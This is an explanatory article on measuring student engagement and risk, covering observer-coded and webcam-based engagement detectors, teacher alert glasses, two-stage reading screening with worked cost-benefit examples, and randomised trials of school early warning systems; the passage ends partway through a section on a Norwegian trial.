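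Some students click through a tutoring program to move on without learning the material, which researchers call "gaming the system". Ryan Baker, who studies educational software, and his colleagues began recording this behavior in 2004, when students using one such program were learning less than predicted. Classroom visits showed that many of them were gaming it. A simple count of clicks could have ranked these students among the most engaged.

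Emotions are also hard to read. Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo's *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual* gives classroom observers a long list of ambiguous cases. A student who is concentrating may scowl, many people smile when they are frustrated, and a yawn may only mean that someone is tired. The manual also describes a student who is crying so hard that they are gasping for breath but is still answering the questions, a combination that a single engagement score can't capture.

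### Training a detector on observers' codes

Researchers often use BROMP, a classroom observation method, to build detectors that work from software logs. An observer watches students one at a time, in an order fixed beforehand, while they use educational software in class. The University of Pennsylvania explains that the fixed order avoids a bias towards the more interesting activities in the room. The observer has up to 20 seconds per student to record the first behaviour and the first emotion they see. The usual behaviours are on task, on-task conversation, off task and gaming the system. The usual emotions are boredom, confusion, engaged concentration and frustration. The observer records anything else as a question mark.

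Researchers then match each code with the software's log for the same moment, which may contain answers, hint requests and pauses. An algorithm searches for log patterns that accompany each code. For instance, a burst of hint requests might accompany gaming the system. The finished detector uses only the log, so it can run in every lesson without an observer.

The log also limits what a detector can distinguish. Chatting to a neighbour and reading a magazine both appear as a pause, so researchers building a detector record both as off task. Doing rough work on paper also appears as a pause, but under the manual, observers count it as on task. The detector must estimate from the clicks before and after a pause whether the student was on task.

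### How much do labellers agree?

If two observers often disagree about the same student, a model has nothing stable to learn. The percentage of cases on which they agree can look high just because one code is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two observers watch 100 students, and each marks 90 as on task and 10 as off task. They would agree on 82% of students by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

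Those two would fail the BROMP test. A trainee must reach a kappa of 0.6 against a certified observer, separately for behaviour and emotion, and trainers recommend at least 60 observations before checking agreement. Ocumpaugh and colleagues acknowledge that any pass mark is arbitrary, and they typically find lower agreement on emotions than on behaviour. They also exclude every observation that either person labelled with a question mark, so the kappa measures agreement on the clearer cases, while a detector in daily use is applied to unclear ones as well.

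A high kappa shows that observers agree with each other, but they could all be making the same mistake, such as reading concentration as confusion. Ocumpaugh and colleagues accept that emotions have no gold standard. The student, the teacher, a classmate and an observer may each describe the same moment differently, and it isn't clear whose account is most accurate. Students' own reports also have weaknesses, because asking during the lesson interrupts the work and asking afterwards relies on memory.

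### Training a detector on webcam video

In *DAiSEE*, Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) present a dataset that researchers still use to test webcam-based engagement detectors. They filmed 112 students at their computers watching one educational and one recreational video, 20 minutes in all, and cut the recordings into ten-second clips. Ten online workers rated each clip from very low to very high on engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration.

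Two teams of three psychologists rated 1,157 of the clips so that the researchers could identify unreliable workers. The researchers measured each worker's agreement with the psychologists using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, and dropped every worker who scored below 0.5. They then dropped every clip with fewer than four remaining ratings, which reduced the number of clips from 12,583 to 9,068. They combined the remaining ratings into one label per clip using a statistical procedure that accounted for each worker's estimated error rate. These labels matched the psychologists' on 70% of the clips they had rated, so even a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would disagree with the psychologists on about 30% of those clips.

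Developers should hold out whole students for testing, not single clips, because clips of one person share a face and surroundings. If some of a student's clips are in the training data, the model can recognise the student and repeat the label that student usually gets. Gupta and colleagues kept each student's clips in the same data split. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) provides evidence of this risk. Representations of DAiSEE frames from CLIP, a widely used image model, clustered by person and appearance, with all four engagement levels mixed in every cluster.

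DAiSEE also has very few examples of disengagement, with only 520 of its 9,068 clips (5.7%) labeled as low or very low engagement. The test set has 88 such clips out of 1,784, according to *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Ordinal Engagement Measurement* (2025). When Gupta and colleagues reduced the four levels to "engaged" and "not engaged", their model was right 94.6% of the time, but labeling every clip "engaged" would have been right 94.3% of the time.

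### Results from 2025 and 2026

Goyal and colleagues tested five general-purpose models that process images and text, without first training them to recognise engagement. Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, ran similar tests on EngageNet, a set of clips of 127 people aged 18 to 37 using a learning website. The table gives the highest accuracy in each test. For comparison, the first row shows a published result, quoted by Goyal and colleagues, for a detector trained specifically on DAiSEE. The last column shows the accuracy of always choosing the most common level or, for EngageNet, of picking one of the four levels at random.

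| Test | Who or what set the labels | Accuracy | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, 1,784 DAiSEE clips | Online workers | 62.3% (κ = 0.37) | 49.4% |
| General models, 300 DAiSEE clips | Online workers | 39.0% (κ = 0.10) | 35.3% |
| General models, 1,071 EngageNet clips | Three experts per clip | 45.3% | 25% |
| General models, 1,168 classroom images | A formula based on visible behaviour | 67.9% (κ = 0.58) | 54.5% |

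The general models did little better than guessing on DAiSEE's individual faces. Their results were also unstable. The accuracy of one model, LLaVA, ranged from 5% to 39% on the same images, depending on how the researchers worded the instructions. GPT-4o gave the same answer across three runs for only 68% of images. When the researchers told it to describe the student's expression first, it refused about 98% of the time. These five models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and each received only one frame per clip. Current systems may well do better, but a higher score would still only mean closer agreement with the same doubtful labels.

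The best result on EngageNet came from asking a model 15 yes-or-no questions about gaze, expression, posture and distractions, instead of asking only for an overall rating. The 1,071 clips show 11 people, so clips of 11 other people could easily give a different result.

The classroom images gave better results partly because their labels were based on visible actions, which are easier to agree on than states of mind. Annotators marked what each student was doing, and a formula converted this into points: 0 for using a phone or bowing the head, 1 for leaning over the table, 2 for reading or writing, and 3 for raising a hand. A student who bows their head to think therefore gets no points. The class average determined the label. This average can help a teacher decide to change the activity, but it can't show which student needs a visit.

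Some newer methods add context that a single image lacks. *Context Matters* (2026) describes a system that lists a student's actions over two minutes and analyzes them alongside what the class is doing. Vedernikov (2026), in *PriorNet*, records moments when the camera detects no face, which earlier systems usually treated as errors. The student may have turned to a friend, or the light may just be poor, and Vedernikov leaves the model to learn when these gaps matter. Platt, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?*, gave a language model data on posture and gaze from classroom video. Their findings are preliminary, and the model struggled to reason about the layout of the room.

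### Can software read a feeling from a face?

The psychologist Paul Ekman described several basic emotions as universal across cultures. Other researchers dispute this and point to differences in how cultures express and name feelings. Whether or not they are universal, many of the basic emotions are rare in lessons, as Ocumpaugh and colleagues note. Teachers are more interested in boredom, confusion and concentration, which are not usually counted as basic emotions.

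The detector in the table's first row beat a simple guess by 13 percentage points, so webcam video helps predict how engaged a student looks to other people. It is much less certain that looking engaged is good evidence of being engaged. BROMP observers use the student's screen, words, posture and interactions with classmates as well as the face, while a webcam detector often has little except the face. Ocumpaugh and colleagues report that observers agree substantially less when they try to focus on specific cues. Gupta and colleagues found that Affdex, a commercial program of the time, could rate students as attentive when their eyes were closed.

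Comparing a detector with students' own accounts would be a more direct test. Vedernikov and colleagues use two datasets that allow this. In PAFE, 15 university students watching an online lecture reported every 40 seconds whether they were focused. In DREAMS, 32 people rated their own engagement with video clips. These labels are closer to what a detector is supposed to measure, but the samples are too small to represent a school. The dispute also matters legally because the EU bans most systems that infer students' emotions, as a later section explains.

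### Students unlike those in the data

The students in DAiSEE were all Asian and aged 18 to 30, and 80 of the 112 were men. Good results on them, or on EngageNet's adults, would be very weak evidence that a system works for pupils at a primary school in Brazil.

The accuracy of engagement estimates can vary between datasets. *Generalizable Engagement Estimation in Conversation via Domain Prompting and Parallel Attention* (2025) describes a model that estimates engagement in conversations rather than lessons. The model scored 0.79 on a dataset called NoXi Base and 0.58 on its Japanese counterpart, NoXi-J, on a scale where 1 means that predictions match human ratings exactly. Culture may not be the only reason for the gap, because the ratings in NoXi Base also fluctuate much more than those in NoXi-J.

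Human observers also have trouble reading emotions across cultures. When researchers adapted BROMP for India, local colleagues told them that students there consider it inappropriate to show frustration, so observers code contempt instead. Observers from abroad sometimes fail the agreement test for emotions, and when the manual was written, only three of nearly 130 certified observers had qualified outside their own country. A detector trained on American codes would check for frustration in Indian classrooms, where students tend to hide it.

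There is much less evidence on disabled and neurodivergent students. Gupta and colleagues describe their students by age, sex and race but not by disability, so nobody can check from that description whether the labels were fair to disabled students. They may not have been, because some autistic students listen better when they avoid eye contact, some students with ADHD fidget while they concentrate, and facial paralysis can make an interested student look blank. An online worker who sees ten seconds of video knows none of this about the student, and a model trained on that worker's ratings would learn the same mistakes. Gupta and colleagues also suggest using engagement levels to look for early signs of autism or ADHD. If such signs affect the score, a teacher could easily mistake a disability for lack of effort. A school should therefore test a detector with its own disabled students, and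 ask them how they look when they are concentrating, before it relies on any flag.

### What teachers did with live alerts

The best argument for these tools is that a teacher can't watch 30 students at once and tends to notice those who raise a hand. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses that showed teachers symbols above students' heads while the students worked with maths software. The alerts were based on the software's logs of students' work, not their faces. A "Zzz" appeared after two minutes without work, according to The Hechinger Report. Other alerts marked students who were overusing hints or repeatedly getting answers wrong. Teachers could also open a student's recent errors, and they often used these to question the software's diagnosis.

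The researchers tested Lumilo with 343 middle-school students in 18 classes taught by eight experienced teachers. They randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions: a teacher with the full version of the glasses, a teacher whose glasses could show a student's screen from a distance but gave no alerts, or a teacher without glasses. Students took a test on linear equations, used the software for two lessons and took another test. The researchers excluded 57 students who had missed a day and analysed results for the other 286.

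Students whose teachers had the full glasses learned more than students in either of the other conditions. These teachers spent much more of their time with students who had scored poorly on the first test, and those students gained more than similar students in the other conditions. Students with high initial scores did about equally well in all three conditions. The visits averaged about 24 seconds in classroom observations.

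More than half of the gain also appeared in classes where the glasses gave no alerts, according to The Hechinger Report, so the alerts explain only part of it. Tes, a British education magazine, reports that students in those classes were less likely to game the software. The researchers suggest that knowing a teacher was monitoring them may have motivated the students. Holstein told The Hechinger Report that this effect would probably fade as the novelty wore off, and that he would not encourage students to feel policed.

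This is good evidence that log-based alerts can usefully direct a teacher's attention, since the full glasses also outperformed the glasses without alerts. But the trial had only about six classes per condition and covered two lessons on one topic, and it is not evidence for webcam detectors. A larger test may follow. The US Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a grant of nearly $2 million to develop and pilot a successor, Lumilo 2, by June 2027.

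### What a teacher can infer from a flag

An engagement flag shows a teacher that a student's clicks or appearance resemble those of students whom observers called disengaged. A log-based flag can be quite informative about behaviour, because logs record events such as two minutes without a click or a run of rapid hint requests. Any reason given for these events is a guess, and a webcam flag involves guessing about the behaviour as well.

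False alarms are likely to be common because low engagement is rare in the data. Suppose a webcam detector had 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, as in the earlier college example, and 5.7% of ten-second clips showed low engagement, as in DAiSEE. Only about 27% of its flags would be correct. In a 50-minute lesson with 30 students, it would produce roughly 850 false alarms unless the software combined clips over longer periods.

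A short conversation gives the teacher independent evidence. In one pilot lesson, Lumilo marked a seventh-grader as possibly off task. The teacher thought this was out of character and asked how the student was feeling. The student had just been through a break-up, and the teacher offered a day off from maths. In another pilot class, an alert flagged a student for possible hint abuse. The student turned out to be colour-blind and could not see the green and red that the software used to mark answers right or wrong. Both alerts reflected real behaviour, but a reprimand would have been wrong in both cases.

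Asking students about their work often reveals more than asking whether they are paying attention, since most will say they are listening. Holstein and Aleven heard teachers ask "So what should you do next?" and "Why did you subtract x from the right side?" A student who can answer has probably been thinking, even if their face is blank. One who can't may need help with the maths, and a follow-up question about how the day is going may uncover a different problem. Some students may be too embarrassed to answer honestly, so a teacher should also look at the work on the screen. Software could make this easier by showing what triggered the flag. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) proposes tools that answer teachers' questions from the logs and report how uncertain those answers are.

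An unnecessary question takes less than a minute, so even an unreliable flag can justify asking a student one, but it doesn't justify lowering a participation grade or calling a parent. Teachers also need to ask unflagged students the same questions, because a webcam system may never flag a student who looks steadily at the screen while thinking about something else.

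## Two-step screening for reading difficulties

A teacher who talks to a student before acting on a flag is gathering further evidence, and researchers have studied this step directly in early reading. Many primary schools give every child a short test to find those likely to struggle. Some then give the low scorers a second test before deciding who gets extra lessons. Researchers can use the children's results on a later reading exam to count the false alarms the second test removes and the struggling readers it wrongly clears.

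### A short test for everyone

Universal screening means testing every child, including those nobody is worried about. The National Center on Improving Literacy (2026), which advises US schools, recommends doing this several times a year in all grades. Kindergartners might name letters. Older children might read aloud for a minute while an adult counts the words they get right, a measure called oral reading fluency. Others take a computer-adaptive test, in which each question depends on the child's earlier answers. The school flags children who score below a cut-off.

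Reading Rockets, a US website about teaching reading, gives results for 1,000 kindergartners who took a letter-identification test. Researchers wanted to find the children who would be among the weakest fifth of readers in first grade. When they flagged the 250 lowest scorers, they correctly identified 118 of these children, missed 73, and raised 132 false alarms. A stricter cut-off flagged 100 children but missed 131 of the weak readers.

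Advice to schools usually favours accepting some false alarms in order to miss fewer children at risk. RTI Action Network's *Screening for Reading Problems in an RTI Framework* recommends tests that find nearly every child at risk, as long as the number of false alarms stays manageable. (In RTI, or response to intervention, schools give more intensive help to children who do not improve with ordinary teaching or light support.) Norway's national reading tests flag roughly the lowest-scoring 20% of children, and a teacher or local school psychologist follows up. According to *Setting Discontinue Rules for Progressive Tests*, a false alarm there does a child little harm unless it leads to a negative label.

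### What a second test changes

In a gated design, only the children who fail the first test take a second, usually longer one. The rest return to ordinary lessons. The second step can also be progress monitoring, in which a child takes short tests of equal difficulty every week or so and the teacher looks at how fast the child improves.

Suppose the 1,000 students in the earlier example are first-graders, and 100 of them will fall behind in reading without help. The first test correctly flags 60 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 other children. The 150 flagged children then take a second test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

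| | Will fall behind | Will not | Share who will fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first test | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Flagged by both tests | 48 | 18 | 73% |
| Cleared by the second test | 12 | 72 | 14% |

The second test raises precision from 40% to 73%, but it also clears 12 children who needed help. The first test had already missed another 40, whom a gated design never retests. Of the 84 children cleared by the second test, 14% will fall behind, compared with 10% of the whole year group, so a teacher should still monitor them.

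Klingbeil, Latham and colleagues (2022) give the same percentages in a table in *Toward an Evidence-Based Assessment Approach to Academic Screening in Schools*. They consider a rule under which a school intervenes if a child's risk after testing is at least 50% and does not intervene if it is at most 10%. A school can decide every case under this rule using one test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity only where the base rate is between 25% and 45%.

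They compared that range with state reading results from districts in Wisconsin, Florida and Oregon. Only 26% of the base rates fell inside it, and nearly 72% were above it because many children fell short of the state standard. The average base rate in Wisconsin was 54%. At that rate, a child who passes the test still has about a 14% chance of falling short of the standard. Under this rule, the children who need a second test are therefore those who passed, but a gated design would retest those who failed.

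### When is the check worth making?

Let B be the gain from helping a child who needs it and H the harm from helping one who doesn't, as in the H/(H + B) rule for acting on a flag. Let k be the cost of one check, in the same units. Helping every flagged child yields 60B − 90H. Checking first yields 48B − 18H − 150k. Checking is therefore better when

72H > 12B + 150k.

The left side is the harm avoided by sparing 72 children an intervention they didn't need. The right side is the benefit lost by the 12 children who are wrongly dropped, plus the cost of 150 checks. Even if the checks cost nothing, they are worthwhile only if H is more than a sixth of B. Below that level, the 14% risk among the cleared children is enough to justify helping them too, so the check cannot improve the school's decision.

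The table applies this to three interventions. The values for the phone call and the lower track come from the earlier example, and those for the reading group are also invented.

| Intervention | B | H | Help everyone flagged | Check first, if free | Highest k worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call home | 20 | 1 | 1,110 | 942 | None |
| Small reading group | 10 | 2 | 420 | 444 | 0.16 |
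| Move to a lower track | 10 | 10 | −300 | 300 | 2 |

Checking flagged students before a phone call makes the result worse, even if the check costs nothing. Checking helps only slightly for the reading group but makes a large difference for the change of track. For the change of track, the school should also compare checking with moving nobody, because moving nobody is better than moving everyone flagged.

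The case for a second test is stronger when places are short. If the reading group has room for 66 children, choosing them at random from the 150 flagged would include about 26 who need it, while choosing them with the second test would include 48. The school could get part of that improvement without more testing by taking the lowest scorers first.

Barrett, Johnson and colleagues, in *Comparing the Cost-Accuracy Ratio of Multiple Approaches to Reading Screening*, give an idea of the size of k. They studied 110 third-graders at one Michigan school, where one autumn round of testing cost about $17, $20 or $51 per child, depending on the test. Most of the $51 paid for staff time to give and score the test, which could have gone into teaching.

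### What researchers found with real tests

In *Selecting At-Risk First-Grade Readers for Early Intervention*, Compton, Fuchs and colleagues (2010) studied 355 first-graders. Their basic set of tests covered speech sounds, rapid naming, vocabulary and the number of words a child could read from a list in a minute. They then added other measures to see which removed false alarms. Two did: repeating the word-list test over several weeks, and dynamic assessment, in which an adult teaches a child something new and records how much help the child needs to learn it. Adding oral reading fluency or running records (a teacher's notes on a child's errors while reading a text) did not remove false alarms. One explanation is that the two successful additions measured how a child learns, while the other two measured again how well the child could already read.

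Compton and colleagues also gave children a quick test of reading made-up words first, which reduced the number who had to take the full set of tests. That reduction is a good reason to screen in two steps, even if the final list of flagged children stays much the same.

Later studies of older children are less encouraging. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multivariate Universal Screening Procedures for Reading*, Klingbeil, Nelson and colleagues (2017) used records of 1,307 students in grades three to five to simulate whom a gated design would have flagged. The students had taken a computer-adaptive test called MAP, a short standard reading task and a running record. The gated design raised specificity but lowered sensitivity. In fourth grade, MAP alone gave the best balance between the two. In third and fifth grade, the researchers preferred combining MAP with the short task.

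Forcht and Van Norman (2024), in *Comparison of screening methods for computer adaptive tests*, ran a similar simulation with 13,009 students in grades three to eight, using the Star Reading and Star Math tests. The gated method had an average sensitivity of 42%, so it missed more than half of the students who later fell short, and an average specificity of 97%. These figures are close to the 48% and 98% that the two steps reach together in the worked example. The only method with both sensitivity and specificity above 70% was a single reading test used to predict reading results. Forcht and Van Norman conclude that their results cannot justify using several tests.

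*Direct vs. Multigate*, the National Center on Improving Literacy's summary of a study by VanMeveren and colleagues, is more favourable, reporting that a second test can improve accuracy. Whether it does probably depends on which tests and cut-offs a school combines. A school can also reduce false alarms by making the first cut-off stricter, so a second test is worthwhile only if it misses fewer struggling readers than a stricter cut-off would. All of these studies compare predictions with later scores, so they don't show whether children learn to read better in schools that test twice.

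The cut-off can be a bigger problem than the number of tests. At Barrett and colleagues' school, the publishers' cut-offs identified only about three to six of every ten children who needed help. Lekwa, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for learning environments in academic screening*, found the opposite error among 1,554 third-graders at 12 charter schools. The published cut-offs for MAP would have flagged nearly everyone who later fell short, but also more than three-quarters of those who did not (a specificity below 25%). With a cut-off fitted to these schools, sensitivity in reading was 83% and specificity was 53%.

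Schools could also save testing time by using students' scores instead of a yes-or-no flag. Klingbeil, Van Norman and colleagues (2019) point out that such a flag discards information about the size of the risk. Lekwa and colleagues found that very low and very high scorers were unlikely to be misclassified, so a school could help the lowest scorers at once and retest only those near the cut-off.

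*NEUROCOG-DysNet*, a 2026 machine-learning screener for dyslexia, sorts people into four levels of risk. Dyslexia was present in 69% of people in the highest level and 43% of those in the next. The developers suggest referring the first group to a specialist at once and monitoring the second more closely. About 97% of the people the screener cleared did not have dyslexia. These results come from a single dataset, and the developers say the system needs testing on other groups before any clinical use.

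### Tests that make the same mistakes

The worked example assumes that errors on the two reading tests are unrelated. They are often related, because a child who is shy with strangers, has a cold or doesn't understand the instructions may do badly on both.

Suppose the second test repeats the first result for half of the flagged children and is independent for the others. Of the 60 correct flags, it keeps 30 automatically and 24 of the other 30, making 54. Of the 90 false alarms, it keeps 45 automatically and 9 of the other 45, which also makes 54. Precision is now only 50%, compared with 73% for an independent test. The school drops 6 children who need help instead of 12, but it also removes only 36 false alarms instead of 72. Checking pays when

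36H > 6B + 150k,

so the school gets half the value for the same price. For the small reading group, the highest k worth paying falls from 0.16 to 0.08. A test that always agreed with the first would cost 150k and change nothing, although two matching results might make the staff feel more certain.

Developers usually calculate the second test's published accuracy for all children, so it won't reveal this problem. A school needs to know how well the test works among children who have already failed the first one.

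Two tests are more likely to misclassify different children if they measure different skills. The Texas Center for Learning Disabilities reports that adding a vocabulary test to a test of reading made-up words improved accuracy in kindergarten. At the Michigan school, Barrett and colleagues got the best results by combining Star Reading, a multiple-choice test of vocabulary and comprehension, with a test of reading aloud. The combination had a sensitivity of about 91% and a specificity of about 87%, but the researchers chose the cut-offs and measured accuracy on the same 110 children, which makes the figures look better than they would elsewhere.

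Automated scoring can introduce a new error that affects both tests. *KIRA* (2026) describes a screener that scores children's fluency as they read aloud and analyses individual speech sounds for a teacher's report. Its developers trained it further on children's speech because most speech recognition is trained on adult speech and works poorly on children. If a school used the same recogniser for both tests, a child whose speech it misrecognised could fail twice. Accent and dialect pose a similar risk. Kappan, a US education magazine, describes Multitudes, a screener free to California's public schools that takes dialects of African American English into account.

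A conversation with the child or a parent differs more from the first test than another minute of reading aloud does. Such sources may often disagree with the original data. A later section describes a student survey and university analytics that disagree in this way.

### The cost of waiting

A second test takes time to arrange, and progress monitoring takes longer still. The Texas Center recommends monitoring flagged readers for four to eight weeks to reduce false alarms. Eight weeks is more than a fifth of a typical American school year. If D is the benefit that each of the 48 correctly confirmed children loses by waiting, checking pays only when

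72H > 12B + 150k + 48D.

For the small reading group, even a free check is not worthwhile once D reaches 0.5, which is 5% of the benefit of the help. Waiting matters much less before a change of track, where a wrong decision does more harm.

There is good evidence that delaying extra help harms early reading. Al Otaiba, Connor and colleagues (2014), in *To Wait in Tier 1 or Intervene Immediately*, ran a randomised trial with 522 first-graders in 34 classrooms. In one group, children with low screening scores began extra lessons immediately. In the other, they first had ordinary teaching while staff monitored their progress. The extra lessons were the same in both groups, but the children who could start at once finished about a third of a standard deviation ahead. The delay in this trial was for progress monitoring, so waiting until the next morning for a second test would presumably do much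 less harm.

Some children also never reach the second step. *Burden of Neurodevelopmental Disorders in Kenyan Children* describes a two-stage study, not about reading, in which 708 of the 2,361 children who screened positive (30%) did not have the second assessment. If the same share of the 150 flagged first-graders missed theirs, and the school helped only confirmed cases, about 34 of the 60 who needed help would get it. A school can avoid this by helping any flagged child who misses the second assessment by default. The Kenyan researchers also assessed 559 randomly chosen children who had passed the first stage. Schools could do this on a small scale to estimate how many struggling readers their first test misses.

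### Using support as the second test

A school can start light support for every flagged child right away and use each child's response as further evidence. Blueprints' *Targeted Reading Instruction* describes a programme in which the classroom teacher works with one struggling reader for 15 minutes at a time until the child is making rapid progress, then moves on to another. Children who don't respond can then get a fuller assessment or more intensive help.

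A Brazilian study shows how much a second step can shorten the list of children referred to specialists. *Screening Protocol for Early Identification of Brazilian Children at Risk for Dyslexia* reports that researchers screened 156 students and flagged 62. After lessons on the sounds of speech, 12 were still at risk, and a team of specialists assessed them. The lessons may have helped many of the other 50, but some were probably false alarms, and children chosen for low scores tend to do better on the next test anyway. This makes it hard to tell whether the lessons worked, but it matters little for the immediate decision about whom to assess, because those 50 children no longer met the criteria for risk.

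Lekwa and colleagues found a related pattern in ordinary classrooms, where false alarms in reading were more common when observers rated the teaching more highly. Good teaching after the autumn test probably turned some correct flags into apparent false alarms, as successful help does for students at risk of dropping out. The researchers found no such pattern in maths.

A poor response to teaching doesn't necessarily mean a child is at risk of dyslexia, since the child may have missed sessions or received the wrong kind of help. *Response to intervention as an identification strategy of the risk for dyslexia* therefore recommends looking at the learning curve and persistent errors as well as the final score. Its programme consisted of 12 weekly two-hour sessions in groups of five, which is a lot of teaching for a child who doesn't need it.

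Even lighter support can do harm if it replaces something better. Balu, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Response to Intervention Practices for Elementary School Reading*, compared children just below and just above their schools' cut-offs, much as Perdomo and colleagues did in Wisconsin. First-graders just below the cut-off, whom the schools had assigned to extra help, later scored about 0.17 standard deviations lower on a reading test than those just above it. They may have missed useful class lessons, or the help may not have suited them. The result applies only to borderline children, but it is a reason to give support on top of normal reading lessons and to stop it when a child no longer needs it.

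### Finding out why a child is struggling

Like a dropout score, a short reading test doesn't show why a child is at risk. One child may be unable to sound out words, another may read them accurately but not know what they mean, and a third may need glasses. *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Early Elementary Mathematics Screener and Diagnostic Tool* recommends a second stage long enough to confirm the risk and diagnose the child's needs.

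The combination of tests at the Michigan school flagged 51 children with low scores on Star Reading, who might need help with several skills. It also flagged 14 whose Star scores were adequate but who read fewer than 81 words correctly in a minute. Barrett and colleagues suggest that these 14 needed practice only in decoding and fluency, and that some may have been using good spoken language to guess the answers on Star. A gated design that began with Star would have cleared all 14 without testing their oral reading.

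A diagnostic assessment can be worthwhile even if it removes no false alarms, because it can make the help more effective. Suppose it raises the benefit for each child who needs help by 3 units. Assessing all 150 flagged children would then add 180 units for the 60 who need help, so it would be worthwhile if each assessment cost less than 1.2 units. For the small reading group, that limit is more than seven times the limit for a second test that only confirms the risk.

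## Trials of early warning systems in schools

An early warning system flags teenagers for absence or failed courses, but a team of staff usually has to work out the reason, whereas a diagnostic reading test can show why a child is struggling. Researchers have tested whether this routine of flagging and follow-up helps by randomly choosing schools to adopt it and comparing their students with those at other schools. The results cover all students, whereas the Wisconsin estimate applied only to those near a cut-off.

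These trials randomise whole schools because staff who learn a new routine will probably use it with all their students. But students in one school share the same teachers and rules, so 500 students in one school provide much less information than 500 spread over many schools. A trial with tens of thousands of students can therefore give imprecise results.

### A team that reviews the flags

The Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) gives a school a software tool and a routine for using it. AIR's *High School EWIMS Implementation Guide* (2024) calls the routine a data inquiry cycle. The school sets up a team, and staff load attendance, suspensions, grades and credits into the tool. The team looks for why students were flagged before it assigns support, then monitors each student's progress and revises the routine from time to time.

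If ten flagged students all miss the first lesson, for instance, the team might find that their bus arrives late, which counselling would not solve. Education Week (2024) reports that a consortium of eight research groups likewise advises schools to keep analysing root causes alongside using alerts.

*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) tested EWIMS in 73 high schools in three Midwestern states. A lottery gave 37 schools the system for 2014–15, while the other 36 continued their usual practices and waited a year for it. The trial covered 37,671 first- and second-year students.

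| Outcome after one year | EWIMS schools | Other schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of teaching time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed one or more courses | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

In a school of 1,000 students, these differences would mean about 40 fewer chronically absent students and 50 fewer with a failed course. Average grades were also slightly higher in EWIMS schools (2.98 against 2.87), a significant difference that did not show up when grades were measured against the 2.0 cut-off. But the system did not reduce the share of students who were behind on credits. Nobody knows whether it raised graduation rates, because the other schools started using EWIMS a year later and both groups would have used it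 by the time their rates were compared.

REL Midwest, the federally funded laboratory that ran the trial, reports in *A rigorous impact study found the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System* that only two schools reached even a moderate level of implementation, and eight stopped using EWIMS during the year. Staff had trouble importing data into the tool, team members left, and those who remained had too little time. EWIMS schools were more likely than the other schools to have a dedicated team, but they did not review data more often or offer more or different interventions.

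This makes the fall in absence hard to explain. The teams may have directed the usual help to students who needed it more, or staff may have followed up absences more carefully because they knew researchers would count them. Part of the difference could also be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that adopting the package reduced absence and course failure in the first year. It provides very little evidence on whether investigating causes helps, because so few schools completed the full cycle.

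### A half-time coach

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested a similar model with more staff time. *Getting Students to the Finish Line* (2012), a grant description from the US Institute of Education Sciences (IES), sets out the plan for high schools in Alabama. A team of teachers, counsellors and others would meet every two weeks to discuss ninth-graders with warning signs. A half-time coach at each school would bring up-to-date records, guide the discussion and follow up on the team's decisions. IES puts the cost of the coach and outside support at about $44,000 per school per year.

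Martha Mac Iver and colleagues published the main results in 2019. The trial was open to high schools with a graduation rate under 75%, and 41 took part. Twenty had a coach, and the other 21 carried on as usual and received $5,000 a year for participating. *Overview and Evaluation of an Early Warning Indicator and Intervention System* (Davis and Mac Iver, 2022) gives results for 7,985 ninth-graders. The odds of chronic absence were about 19% lower in schools with a coach (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 33%, calculated from the published standard error). Attendance was about 0.6 percentage points higher (−0.01 to 1.2), and the coach had no significant effect on course passing.

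Even the result for chronic absence is fairly weak. The unadjusted rates were almost identical, at 16.5% with a coach and 16.6% without. The difference appeared only after adjustment for earlier attendance and students' backgrounds, which is a legitimate way to make a trial more precise, but a larger raw difference would have been more convincing. The standardised effect on chronic absence was 0.12, about half that in the Midwestern trial. *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS)*, Evidence for ESSA's rating of the programme for US schools, gives the Midwestern figure as 0.23.

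The coaches' logs and interviews show that team meetings and contact with parents were the hardest parts of the routine to maintain. In the second year, 18 of the 20 coaches examined the data weekly, and 15 talked with students often enough to meet the researchers' standard. Only nine held team meetings every two weeks, and only eight met the standard for talking with parents.

Davis and Mac Iver also point out that the state made early warning data available to every school, including those without a coach. The trial therefore measures what a coach and team add when schools can already see the flags, not how useful the flags are. The measured difference may also understate the effect of the coach and team, because practices spread between neighbouring schools or because schools without a coach made a special effort to compete.

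### Teachers who interview flagged students

*Effects of an early warning system on student absence and completion* (2022) reports a Norwegian trial of IKO, a system in which teachers were supposed to talk to each flagged student before anyone chose support. The trial covered 7,677 first-year students in all 42 upper secondary schools in four counties. A lottery assigned 20 schools to IKO, and the other 22 continued their existing work on dropout.

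Before term began, IKO schools used software to flag students with low grades, absence above 6%, a failed or missing grade, or a history of special education. Class teachers then interviewed these students about their whole situation and reported back at a meeting, where staff decided together what help to offer. This ranged from study skills and exam technique to counselling. Schools repeated the check in November and April using preliminary grades.

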